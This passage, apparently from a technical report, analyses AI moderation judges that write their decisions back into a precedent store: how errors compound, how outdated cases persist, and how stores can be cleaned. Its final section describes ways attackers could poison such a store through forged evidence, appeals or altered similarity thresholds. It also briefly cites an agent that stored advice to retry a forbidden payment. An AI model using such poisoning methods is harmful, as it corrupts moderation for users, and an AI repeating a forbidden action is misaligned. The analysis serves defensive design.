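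e also depends on the kind of case. A judge that makes few errors overall may still misread the harassment rule in most posts that name a business owner, so e for those cases could be 90%. The store would then drift toward the misreading, and the precedents would only slow the drift.

### A judge that follows the majority of three

Most of the systems in the earlier sections retrieve several cases. In the second model, the judge draws three random precedents and follows the majority with probability w. If the store is large, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is

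3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

and the next decision is wrong with probability

f(p) = w(3p² − 2p³) + (1 − w)e

The expected share of wrong cases rises when f(p) is greater than p and falls when f(p) is less than p. With w = 0.9 and e = 0.1, f(p) equals p when p is about 1%, 62% or 87%.

| Wrong cases in the store | Chance that the next decision is wrong | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | Falls toward 1% |
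| 50% | 46.0% | Falls toward 1% |
| 70% | 71.6% | Rises toward 87% |
| 95% | 90.3% | Falls toward 87% |

The tipping point is where 62% of the stored precedents are wrong. Below it, the store becomes far more accurate than the judge alone, because two correct precedents usually outvote a single mistake. This is an argument for write-back that the first model leaves out. Above the tipping point, the same voting preserves mistakes, because a draw of three seldom includes two correct precedents. The judge's fresh decisions are still right nine times out of ten, but they make up only a tenth of new cases.

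So a platform could apply a wrong interpretation consistently for years, and comparing new decisions with past ones would do little to reveal the error. Luck in the first few cases also matters. If the judge decides the first three cases of a kind afresh, at least two are wrong 2.8% of the time, which already puts the share of wrong decisions in that part of the store above 62%. In a repository with 1,000 kinds of case, we would expect about 28 to start this way, although some would recover by chance while the store was still small.

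Making more fresh decisions can remove the bad resting point. With e = 0.1, it disappears once w falls to about 0.87, so a judge that decided at least 13% of cases without precedents would always return to a low error rate, though perhaps slowly. Strong copying is useful when the judge's fresh decisions are usually wrong. If the judge errs in 90% of fresh decisions on some kind of case and w is 0.9, the resting points move to 13% and 99%, with the tipping point at 38%. An expert library with only a few wrong labels would then keep the error rate near 13% indefinitely.

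In either model, reversing every outcome the judge sees changes its decision with probability w. The 39-point label effect that Yao and colleagues measured in DeepSeek would therefore correspond to a w of about 0.39 on close calls. At that level, the second model has no trap, and halving the gap in the first model takes about three times as many cases. But w can vary even for a single language model, because it depends on what other information the language model has.

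### Running the loop with language models

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop with five small and medium-sized language models. They invented a company and a figure for it, such as 68.91 million, then changed one digit to make a false version. The store began with ten records. At each of 150 steps, the model read eight randomly chosen records, answered a plain question about the figure, and added its answer to the store.

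In the main test, nine of the first ten records were false. Of 220 runs, 173 ended with mostly false records, 39 ended with fewer than a third false, and eight fell in between. The model had no other way to know the figure, so it was reasonable to trust nine records over one, and the high failure rate is weak evidence about its judgment. The more important result is that the runs split into two groups, as the second model predicts, so an average error rate over many such runs would describe almost none of them.

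Two runs of Gemma 3 27B show how early the split can happen. In both, seven of the first eight records the model read were false. In one run, the model still answered with the true figure, and only 6.9% of the store was false after 150 steps. In the other, it gave the false figure, and the store ended up 99.4% false.

The second model does not explain all of these results. Chen and colleagues used an equation of the same form and measured the chance of a false answer directly from each model's behavior. For four of the five models, the equation predicted that the share of false records would fall from its starting level, yet most runs with those models ended with mostly false records. Stores that began half false failed more often than those that began nine-tenths false. Successive answers were not independent, although the simple models assume they are, and Chen and colleagues cannot yet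 explain how the answers were linked.

The problem also affected a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs. Prior knowledge helped somewhat. When Chen and colleagues used real capital cities instead of invented figures, and every retrieved record was false, models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. Written rules might protect an AI judge in a similar way. The judge can use the text to reject a wrong precedent in a clear case, but the text offers little help in a close call, so we should expect most of the drift from write-back to occur in close calls.

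The search method also changed the outcome. With one false record in ten, 53% of runs ended mostly false under random retrieval, but only 3% did when an embedding search chose the records. With nine false records in ten, the shares were 93% under random retrieval and 100% under embedding search. In a short check, the embedding search returned the same eight records at every step, so new answers never became part of the evidence and could neither corrupt a correct library nor fix a faulty one. A real repository would fall between random retrieval and this fixed set of records, because new cases differ and bring up different precedents.

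### Storing every result or only correct ones

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested write-back on more practical work. Their three agents (language models that carry out tasks) looked up past tasks and outputs before starting a new one. EHRAgent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, AgentDriver planned a car's path, and CIC-IoT Agent identified attacks on networked devices. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, an old model.

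Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for adding to an agent's stored examples. Each agent began with 100 or 180 examples. The strictest policy stored a result only if it matched the known answer closely enough, a check that stood in for a reliable human reviewer. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent added | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
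|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every result | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Results that a language model accepted | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Results that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing for two agents and made almost no difference for the third. The strict policy was best for all three, and with it EHRAgent got about three times as many tasks right as when it stored everything. The strict policy also stored less than half as many records (1,012 against 2,411), so the gain did not come from having more examples.

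Xiong and colleagues then tested whether wrong outputs were responsible. They repeated the AgentDriver experiment with the same retrieved examples, but replaced the agent's past outputs with the correct ones. The corrected version did better from the start. Its lead grew over time when the agent had stored everything or relied on the language model's check, but disappeared under the strict policy. This is good evidence that errors spread through the stored outputs, because both versions retrieved the same examples.

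A weak checker can also lower performance when it removes cases. In another test, the agents deleted records that had repeatedly led to poor results. When results were judged against known answers, CIC-IoT Agent improved from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results instead, the agent fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because such a checker sometimes discards useful examples.

### Why a deleted rule can come back

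Cleaning a repository is harder if it also contains holdings, as lawyers call the general rules drawn from cases. After removing the landlord post and the restaurant post, an AI judge might write the holding "a complaint that names an individual is harassment". This rule is short and easy to apply, but it leaves out the phone number, which was the reason for the first decision.

By the time the platform notices the bad holding and deletes it, the judge may have removed 50 ordinary reviews under it, and those removals stay in the repository. If asked to summarize its recent decisions, the judge may well write the same holding again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. To stop it, the platform also has to find the decisions made under the holding and any other holdings drawn from those decisions. It can do this only if each record lists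 the material the judge read.

The direct evidence that errors reproduce is still weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule as faulty if the agent succeeded at least five percentage points less often on tasks where it retrieved the rule. In most of six settings, new rules drawn from records made under faulty rules were more likely to be faulty themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But agents may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, which would make both the old rule and its successor appear faulty. Wang and colleagues do not report how many rules were in each group, and they present the result only as an association.

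The evidence on what to store is better. Agents built on three language models did household tasks in a text-based simulation, shopped on a simulated website, and carried out elementary science experiments. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type, agents succeeded 53.5% of the time with raw records of past tasks, 49.0% with general rules drawn from those records, and 49.3% with both.

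General rules were still useful when the agent wrote them for one task and then discarded them. Agents that kept only the raw records and wrote temporary guidance from them when past results suggested it would help succeeded 59.9% of the time. In four further comparisons, agents that discarded such guidance after using it did better by 3.3 to 28.0 points than agents that used it and stored it.

A precedent repository could likewise keep the facts, outcome and reasons of each case, and the judge would work out what the retrieved cases have in common each time. The judge might still generalize badly, but the repository would not automatically record that generalization for the next case. The generalization could affect later cases only through the decision it had influenced.

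Even so, a holding that an appeals team has written and approved may well be worth storing, though one that a model has inferred from its own decisions is much riskier. In another simulation, Wang and colleagues gave one model ready-made rules for 30 tasks. It completed 23% of the tasks without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. In this small test, correct rules helped much more than incorrect ones hurt.

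### From agents to judges

Neither study tested a judge that applies written rules. The agents had tasks with known answers, but many close calls have no known answer until someone with authority decides them. The strict policy that worked best for Xiong and colleagues therefore can't be automated for close calls. A platform would need a person to review them, and reviewers can disagree or make mistakes.

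An agent also gets feedback that a judge lacks. For example, its program may crash if it writes faulty code for a query on health records. A judge that removes a legitimate restaurant review gets no sign of the mistake unless the user appeals, and the platform may count the removal as a success. Wrong decisions could therefore stay in a precedent repository longer than they did in these experiments.

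The copying itself probably carries over. Xiong and colleagues found that agents' outputs were more like the stored ones when the new task was more similar to the old, and the label effect shows that some models do much the same with past decisions. Copying would be weaker in a model with no label effect, such as Claude Opus 5.5, but the facts of past cases would still influence it. Nobody has tested what happens when such a model adds its own decisions in close cases to the repository.

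### Deciding which decisions to store

The simplest safeguard is to keep the judge's decisions out of the repository until something other than the judge has confirmed them. Asking the judge to reflect on its own work is not enough. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions forbid it to pay for reservation changes with travel certificates. The agent tries anyway, and the payment fails. The agent then concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again, so the stored lesson recommends a forbidden action. The paper proposes having a different model write the lesson and storing it only if every reviewer approves.

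*ConsistencyGate* (2026) uses repeated checks instead. Before an agent stores a fact, a model scores how well the evidence supports it several times, and the system rejects the fact if the average score is low. This can catch errors that vary between attempts, but it would miss a judge's misreading of a rule if the judge misreads it the same way every time.

Screening new decisions against the existing store is also risky. Researchers in case-based reasoning, an older branch of AI that solves problems by adapting past solutions, have long removed cases that conflict with similar ones, as Yao and colleagues note. This works if most of the similar cases are right. Chen and colleagues tested a majority rule for admitting new records and found that it helped or did no harm when the store started out mostly true. When the store started out mostly false, the rule admitted false records and rejected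 corrections, and every model ended with a store about 99% false. A platform that screened out "inconsistent" decisions might likewise exclude the first correct decision after a run of mistakes.

Marking each record with its source did not help in Chen and colleagues' experiment either, because the source gave no information about whether the record was true. The mark could be more useful in a repository that mixed expert labels with AI decisions, provided the experts were more accurate and the judge took the difference into account.

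The timing of the checks also matters. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues inserted 15 verified records over the 150 steps and varied only when they were added. Without any verified records, 47% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 40% when the records came last, 33% when they were spread evenly, and 20% when they came first. Adding 15 correct records to a store of ten, nine of them false, immediately reduces the false share from 90% to 36%, while adding them to a store of 145 that is 90% false reduces it only to about 82%.

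This suggests that a platform whose human reviewers can check only some decisions should have them concentrate on the first few of each new kind, because those most influence later decisions. A random sample would consist mostly of cases for which the repository already has many precedents.

Mistakes in an older store may still be detectable. Chen and colleagues had four models answer each question eight times, each time with a different random selection of records from a store in which 90% were false. The answers differed for 62% to 75% of the questions. An operator could have the AI judge decide a case several times with different subsets of the relevant precedents, and send the case to a person if the outcomes differed. This would not work if every precedent for that kind of case were wrong.

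### Agreement between judges

A cheaper alternative to human review is to store a decision only if a second AI judge agrees with it. Yang (2026, *AgentTrust*) tested this on 98 decisions about whether an AI agent's action was dangerous. Storing all of a judge's past verdicts raised its accuracy by 2 percentage points, while storing only those on which two judges agreed raised it by 13.

How well such a check works depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each get 10% of yes-or-no cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so only 1.2% of the decisions they agree on are wrong. If they always err on the same cases, they agree on everything, so the second judge catches no errors and 10% of the stored decisions are wrong.

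Actual models are well short of independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the most common one among 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean identical errors. The number of independent judges to which a panel of k judges is equivalent is

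k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more similar models could not raise it above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

If the two judges in the earlier example had errors correlated at 0.39, about 5% of the decisions they agreed on would be wrong, instead of 1.2%. The check would still be worth having, since 5% is half the original error rate, but it would remove far fewer mistakes than if their errors were independent.

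When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and about half of their answers on those items wrongly reported a contradiction. Shared mistakes in one direction are worse for a repository than random errors, because they would repeatedly pass the check and move the interpretation the same way. Kohli tested judgments about language, and the models' errors could be more or less correlated when they apply a content policy.

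The repository itself can make judges' errors more alike. If two judges read the same wrong precedent, both may follow it, so their agreement doesn't show that the decision is right. At least one of them should decide from only the written rules and the facts. Using models from different companies may also help, but Kohli's panel already included seven model families.

Storing only the decisions on which two judges agree selects for easy cases, because judges are most likely to disagree on close calls. The repository will contain fewer errors, but it will fill up with cases that the written rules already settle and hold few of the precedents that people wanted it for. A platform could have people decide the cases on which the judges disagree, and store those decisions with their reasons. Reviewers would also have to check some of the agreed decisions, since both judges can make the same mistake.

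## Policy changes and outdated precedents

A correct decision can become a wrong precedent after it enters the repository. Suppose a platform removes the landlord post in March because it includes a phone number, then revises its harassment policy in June to let people publish business phone numbers. The stored decision now conflicts with the policy. Checks on new entries can't prevent this, so somebody also has to find and correct outdated ones.

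### How a precedent becomes outdated

In the landlord example the rule changed, but a precedent can also become outdated while the rule stays the same. The facts may change, as when new software lets each reader send a restaurant owner a thousand messages. Language may change too. Suppose users start writing "leave him a tip" when they mean "flood him with abuse". The platform was right to keep older posts containing that phrase, but a judge that follows those decisions now will allow posts that call for abuse. An appeals team may also overrule an earlier decision because it thinks the first reviewer misread the rule, even if neither the rule nor the world has changed.

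Rule changes and overrulings usually produce a dated document that lets a platform trace their effects, but changes in facts and language often don't. For example, the announcement of a new messaging feature would not mention harassment precedents, so someone would have to work out which ones it affects.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models acting as personal assistants notice when new information makes an earlier record outdated. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan a commute by bike. The test had 400 scenarios like this, with three questions about each. The best model, from a group that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% correctly. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when the question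 contained it, and an outdated precedent presents an AI judge with a similar assumption. Chao and colleagues suggest revising stored records when new information arrives, so that the model doesn't have to notice the conflict later. A platform could do the same by searching for affected precedents whenever it launches a feature.

### Changing decisions by editing examples

Platforms used to change an automated moderator by retraining it. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, described a faster method developed at Meta. Their library held 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe prompts, each with a label and a short explanation written by a language model. For each new prompt, the system retrieved the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, and a language model trained for this task used them to decide whether the prompt was safe. A new example can take effect within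 minutes or hours, while retraining takes days or weeks.

On a dataset unlike its training data, Class-RAG scored 0.229 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall across all cutoffs. After the researchers added 1,691 examples, some from the same dataset, it scored 0.791. But the dataset's unsafe prompts came from one collection, and its safe prompts were captions of ordinary photographs from another, so part of the improvement may have come from the system learning to tell the two collections apart.

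In a second test, more relevant to policy changes, Chen, Shen and colleagues reversed every label in the original library and removed the explanations. Class-RAG then changed its verdict from safe to unsafe on 99.49% of the safe prompts, but from unsafe to safe on only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying model, Llama 3. Editing the library could therefore easily make Class-RAG stricter, but could hardly make it more lenient. If the platform relabeled the landlord post "keep", a judge with the same bias might still remove similar posts.

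### The CaseLaw policy-change test

CaseLaw, the Xiaohongshu system, has no language model that could resist a new label in this way. Up to 16 precedents from its library of 40,000 vote on each new post. If none is similar enough, a person decides. The extractor, which Lu and colleagues trained on 100,000 annotated posts, also handles images and speech.

Each precedent has its own similarity threshold for voting. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 for a stored case with an open insult and 0.85 for one that relies on a hint. A new post with a similarity of 0.80 to both gets a vote only from the first. Lu and colleagues set each threshold by testing how different values affect the share of violations caught and the share of safe posts wrongly flagged.

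They tested the system on posts about hostility between men and women, which expert moderators had sorted into four levels, from safe to high risk. Then they introduced four exemptions. A post could get a lower risk level if it expressed sadness without hostility, encouraged men and women to solve problems together, gave legal or safety information without linking it to real events or controversies, or discussed one individual factually without generalizing. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts.

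The table gives precision and recall in percent, averaged over the four risk levels.

| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw, with an updated library | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
| Model fine-tuned on labeled posts | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |
| Language model with examples from an unchanged library | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 |
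| Language model with policy information and no examples | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 |

CaseLaw lost less than two points, while the language model with the unchanged library lost about 11. The language model did worst on mid-risk posts, where its precision fell from 64.6% to 47.6% and its recall from 63.4% to 47.0%.

### How much of the difference came from the update

These results don't isolate the effect of updating the library, because the unchanged library was used with a different method, in which a language model reads the retrieved examples and decides. CaseLaw was already about 20 points ahead of that method under the original policy, when both used the same library. The natural comparison would be between CaseLaw with updated labels and CaseLaw with its old ones, but Lu and colleagues do not report it.

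The revision changed 20% of the labels, so a system that kept giving its old answers would be wrong on nearly all of the relabeled posts it had previously got right. If its errors were spread evenly, CaseLaw's accuracy would fall from about 84% to about 0.8 × 84 = 67%. By this rough estimate, the update improved accuracy by about 16 points. That is a large gain, but it isn't evidence that voting adapts better than other methods.

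The same calculation casts doubt on the comparison with Class-RAG. Without any update, its recall should have fallen from 78.6% to about 63%, and it fell to 66.1%. Lu and colleagues call its library "editable", but they don't report editing it after the revision, either in the main text or in the appendices. If they did edit it, the model may not have followed the new labels, because all four exemptions lower a post's risk level and Class-RAG resisted changes in that direction in its original test. The 17-point gap between the two systems after the revision could therefore come from an outdated library, a model that did not follow the new labels, or both. A revision that made the policy stricter might have produced a much smaller gap.

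The update also depended on a lot of expert work. If the relabeled posts were spread evenly, about 8,000 of them were in the library, and the benchmark already contained the moderators' new label for each one. A platform that has just revised its policy has no such labels and doesn't know which cases need them. Rewriting a prompt takes far less work, but the model that had only policy information averaged 46% after the revision. That model was mid-sized and open-weight, and a stronger one might have done much better.

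Lu and colleagues do not report how many posts CaseLaw referred to people. They count each referral as a missed post, so the recall figures imply that CaseLaw referred at most 26% of the posts at any risk level. Even a few percent would be a lot of work on a large platform, and referrals could rise if moderators raised the thresholds in response to a revision.

### Recognizing an overruled precedent

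Courts have commercial services that track whether a decision is still good law. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool whose designers chose not to search case law directly, partly because the results might include decisions that courts had since rejected. The paper cites an estimate that appeals courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions, and calls automatic detection of overturned cases an unsolved research problem.

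*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested an easier version of this problem. Its dataset has 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. Five models received the full text of the later decision, which had a median length of about 17,600 words. In the first task, the model had to name every case that the decision overruled. In the second, it had to say whether the decision overruled a particular case, and the correct answer was always yes. In the third, it had to say whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible.

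| Model | Named the overruled cases | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the impossible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

GPT-5 made far fewer mistakes than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the second task, but an operator might prefer Gemini's. Gemini answered "unknown" 131 times and wrongly answered "false" 5 times, while GPT-5 answered "unknown" 3 times and "false" 55 times. A person can look into an "unknown", but a wrong "false" leaves an overruled precedent in force without anyone noticing. The second task can't measure the opposite mistake, treating a valid precedent as overruled, because the correct answer is always "true".

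Some errors on the first task would also damage a repository. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two earlier cases, and one model named only one of them. If an operator relied on that answer, the other case would remain listed as valid. Current models are probably better at these tasks, and a platform's decisions are far shorter than Supreme Court opinions. But Zhang, Savelka and Ashley gave each model the overruling decision, while an AI judge that retrieves only the older case cannot tell from its text that it was later overruled. The simplest solution is for whoever overrules a precedent to mark its record at the same time.

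### Version tags and expiry dates

A version tag records which version of the rules a reviewer applied. It shows which cases may need checking, but not which are wrong. If the platform used only cases from the current version, every revision would empty the repository. In the CaseLaw test, 40,000 of the 50,000 labels were the same under both policies, so this filter would have discarded four good cases for every outdated one.

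Another approach is to show the judge when each case was decided and let it work out whether the case still applies. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) found that models do this badly. It collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as the 2024 Supreme Court decision that overruled the *Chevron* doctrine on deference to federal agencies. One outdated document changed 30% of the answers that a Llama model had got right without it, and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, these shares rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers in a similar test.

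For 50 of the reversals, models received the same old document with two different current dates, one from before the guidance changed and one from after. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. But if the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on how the prompt presented the information. Smaller models improved less.

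So marking a record "decided March 2026" probably won't stop a judge from following an outdated decision, while marking it "valid until June 14, 2026" might. Ahmed and colleagues did not test version numbers, but a version number alone has the same weakness as a decision date alone, because the judge would have to know what the next version changed. Software can also use an expiry date to remove the case before the judge reads it, which doesn't depend on the model.

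Nobody storing a case knows when it will become outdated. A platform could give every case a fixed life of one year, for example, but this would discard precedents that were still correct and would keep the landlord case for nine months after the June revision. Scheduling cases for review is safer than scheduling them for automatic removal, though it takes more work.

Giving cases less weight as they age has similar problems. Wang and colleagues' agent gives less weight to older evidence when choosing how to use its records, but it does not discount the records themselves, because an old record can still be a useful example. If a rule has not changed, a ten-year-old decision may be the best precedent available, while a decision from last week may already be wrong.

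### Links from old decisions to new ones

A more precise method links each outdated case to the decision or amendment that replaced it. If the links are complete, a simple lookup can find every replaced case. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests what happens when some links are missing.

Shah and colleagues used RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards, because the publisher's index lists which document replaced which. Four AI judges checked answers that cited a replaced document as current. They saw the titles, dates and summaries of both the old document and its replacement, but no sentence saying that one replaced the other. When the judges also saw a correct status line from the index, each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 mistakes. The researchers then deleted half of the links, so that the index listed 24 replaced documents as still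 in force. The table shows how many of those 24 mistakes each judge caught.

| Judge | No status line | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

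With the incomplete index, every judge did worse than with no index. Gemini recognized a replacement from the two texts 23 times out of 24, but it almost always passed the answer when a status line listed the old document as in force. The wording "no replacement recorded" was true in all these cases, yet it still hid most of the mistakes. A repository that labels each case "current" until someone changes the label would create the same problem. If an appeals team overruled the landlord case without linking the two decisions, the label could stop a judge from noticing a conflict it would otherwise have seen.

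Warning the judges about gaps in the index restored most of the lost catches for three of the four. The warning also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of 48 such documents with the plain "in force" line and eight with the warning. For a precedent repository, the equivalent mistake would be to discard the landlord case because a later decision had narrowed it. Software could apply the recorded links and leave the judge to compare the remaining cases, without a status line implying that someone has checked them. Shah and colleagues tested technical standards, whose replacements often have nearly the same title as the original. Two moderation decisions may conflict without looking alike, which would make missing links harder to detect.

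### Re-deciding old cases after an amendment

Links between cases and rule clauses can narrow the search for outdated precedents when a policy changes. If every record names the clause that decided the case, a platform that amends its clause on phone numbers can immediately list the cases to review. The list will omit cases that depend on the clause indirectly. Suppose the platform changes its definition of "public figure", which affects harassment, privacy and impersonation decisions. A record that names only the harassment clause would not appear unless the platform had also linked that clause to the definition. Clause links also don't help when facts or language change but the clauses stay the same.

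Lu and colleagues recommend searching for affected cases by content. Moderators collect typical examples of posts the revision affects, use them to retrieve similar cases, and search separately for key terms. They then inspect the results, correct the labels and reasons, and keep a versioned list of the changes. Lu and colleagues do not report what share of the affected cases this search finds. If it found 90% of 8,000, 800 outdated cases would remain. If those were scattered across the library, corrected neighbors would usually outvote them. But the cases the search misses probably resemble one another, so they may cluster together and continue to outvote corrected cases on similar posts.

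Content search works less well when language changes. CaseLaw assumes that policies change while the meaning of posts stays fairly stable, and its extractor and embedding model stay fixed. If "leave him a tip" becomes a call for abuse, the extractor may not pick out the phrase as suspicious. Relabeling the old posts would make the record wrong, because those posts were harmless when written. The platform needs new cases that use the phrase in its new sense, and perhaps expiry dates on the old ones.

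An AI judge could re-decide the listed cases more cheaply than people could, but it shouldn't see the old outcomes, which could anchor its judgment. It also shouldn't retrieve other cases from the same list. Their outcomes reflect the old policy until someone corrects them, so a vote among them would reproduce that policy. People would therefore have to decide the first few cases under the new text, and the judge could use those as precedents for the rest.

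Reviewers also need to check cases whose outcome stays the same. The landlord post might still break the revised rule because it tells readers to "give him a call". If the record still gives the phone number as the reason, a later judge could use the case to remove posts that the platform now allows.

A random audit can miss a change that affects few cases. Lu and colleagues add batches of cases from the live system if moderators agree with at least 95% of the labels in a sample. If an amendment affects 3% of a batch and the system decides all of those cases under the old policy, the batch can still pass. Reviewers would do better to sample cases under the affected clause separately.

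### Deleting cases

Researchers in case-based reasoning have developed ways to choose cases for deletion. Dennis Wilson's 1972 editing rule deletes a case if most of its nearest neighbors, usually three, have a different label. After a policy change, the rule can remove the last outdated cases once most of the cases around them have been corrected. If applied early in the revision, it would delete the first corrected cases, just as a majority check on new entries would reject them.

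Wilson's rule can also delete legitimate exceptions. Under the revised Xiaohongshu policy, a factual account of one abusive husband may be acceptable, while a similar post that blames all men is not. The two posts may be close neighbors in the library, and if it holds more posts of the second kind, the rule will delete the acceptable one. It is safer to send cases whose labels differ from their neighbors' to human review.

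Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering to Forget*, asked what a system loses when it deletes cases to keep searches fast. They define the coverage of a case c as the set of problems it can solve, and estimate this by checking which other stored cases it could solve. Reachable(c) is the set of stored cases that can solve c. A case is pivotal if

Reachable(c) = {c}

which means that no other case can replace it. A case is auxiliary if another case that can solve it also covers everything it covers, so deleting it costs nothing. Between these extremes, support cases come in groups with the same coverage, and spanning cases connect areas that other cases already cover. Either kind can become essential if the system deletes the cases around it. Smyth and Keane's method, footprint deletion, therefore removes auxiliary cases first, then support cases, spanning cases and finally pivotal ones.

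In a test on a system that estimated house prices, with 160 problems and a limit of 75 stored cases, footprint deletion preserved the system's ability to solve every problem. Random deletion reduced this to 86%, and a method that deleted the least useful cases, judged by how often they applied and how much work they saved, reduced it to 80%. The last result suggests that it is risky for platforms to delete precedents nobody has retrieved for a year, because a rarely used precedent may be the only one of its kind.

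CaseLaw's results are consistent with this. Halving the library from 40,000 cases to 20,000 lowered its average F1 from 83.8% to 78.4%, and cutting it to 1,000 lowered it to 64.0%. But a library of 40,000 in which three-quarters of the cases had near-duplicates scored only 69.5%. A platform can often delete duplicates safely if it keeps at least one case from each group. It also has to monitor the balance between labels, because average F1 fell to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest. Relabeling can upset this balance too, since exemptions like Xiaohongshu's move cases from higher risk levels to lower ones.

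Smyth and Keane measure whether a system can solve a problem, not whether its answer follows the current rules. A case may therefore be pivotal, meaning that no other case can replace it, even though it is outdated. Relabeling the case to match the current rules corrects the wrong precedent, whereas deleting it would leave the judge with none.

Deletion can also reopen questions that a decision had settled. In the harassment example with five factors, two precedents fixed 12 of the 32 possible fact sets. If the platform deletes the second, in which quoting the target justified keeping the post, eight of those fact sets become open again, and a later judge may decide them the other way without contradicting any remaining precedent. If the platform deletes an overruled case instead, it loses the evidence that someone considered a reading of the rule and rejected it. An AI judge that tends toward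 the old reading may adopt it again, and write-back would return it to the repository.

In experiments by Yao and colleagues, a warning only partly stopped DeepSeek from following wrong outcomes, so an overruled case could still mislead a judge that retrieves it. A platform could move the old record to an archive that reviewers can search but the judge can't, and store the same facts in the active repository with the new outcome and reasons. Mistakes in this process would be easy to undo, and *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends making decisions to keep or delete information reversible.

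## Deliberate corruption of stored cases

The restaurant owner in the harassment example wants the platform to remove bad reviews, and one favorable precedent could lead it to remove hundreds of them. Wrong outcomes stored by accident can do similar damage, but someone who deliberately corrupts a repository can choose which cases to change and make several false ones support each other.

### Where an attacker could reach the repository

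With write-back, a person can corrupt a stored case without access to the repository. Anyone who submits or reports a post supplies facts that may end up in a stored case. Appeals offer another opportunity, because the person appealing chooses which decision the reviewers reconsider and tells them one side of the story. A user can also forge the evidence behind a decision, such as a screenshot.

An employee, a labeling contractor or an intruder with access to the repository could change a stored outcome or the reasons for it. In CaseLaw, Lu and colleagues also store a similarity threshold with each case. An attacker could lower that threshold and leave the outcome and reasons unchanged, so that an unusual case would count in the vote on posts that barely resemble it. A reviewer who checked only the label would find nothing wrong. If a language model writes a summary or a general holding from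 several cases, anything that misleads the model can corrupt what it writes, even if the cases are intact.

### What researchers have attacked so far

Most poisoning tests target the general memory of AI agents, which holds facts, preferences and records of past tasks. Hardly any target a store of decided cases. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, nine of which describe attacks on AI judges or attacks that use them. None of the nine targets a store of past decisions.

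Some results from attacks on training data and rubrics also matter for precedents. In one study, poisoning 1% of a judge's training data roughly tripled the score it gave the attacker. In another, small edits to a judge's written rubric lowered its accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9%, although it still did well on the benchmark used to check it. Independent evaluators rated the edited rubrics higher than the originals. The reasons in a case record work much like a small rubric, so a corrupted reason might also read better than a genuine one.

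In the closest test to deliberate corruption of decided cases, Yao and colleagues reversed every outcome in their store. The test involved no attacker, and a real attacker would probably change only a few records to avoid notice.

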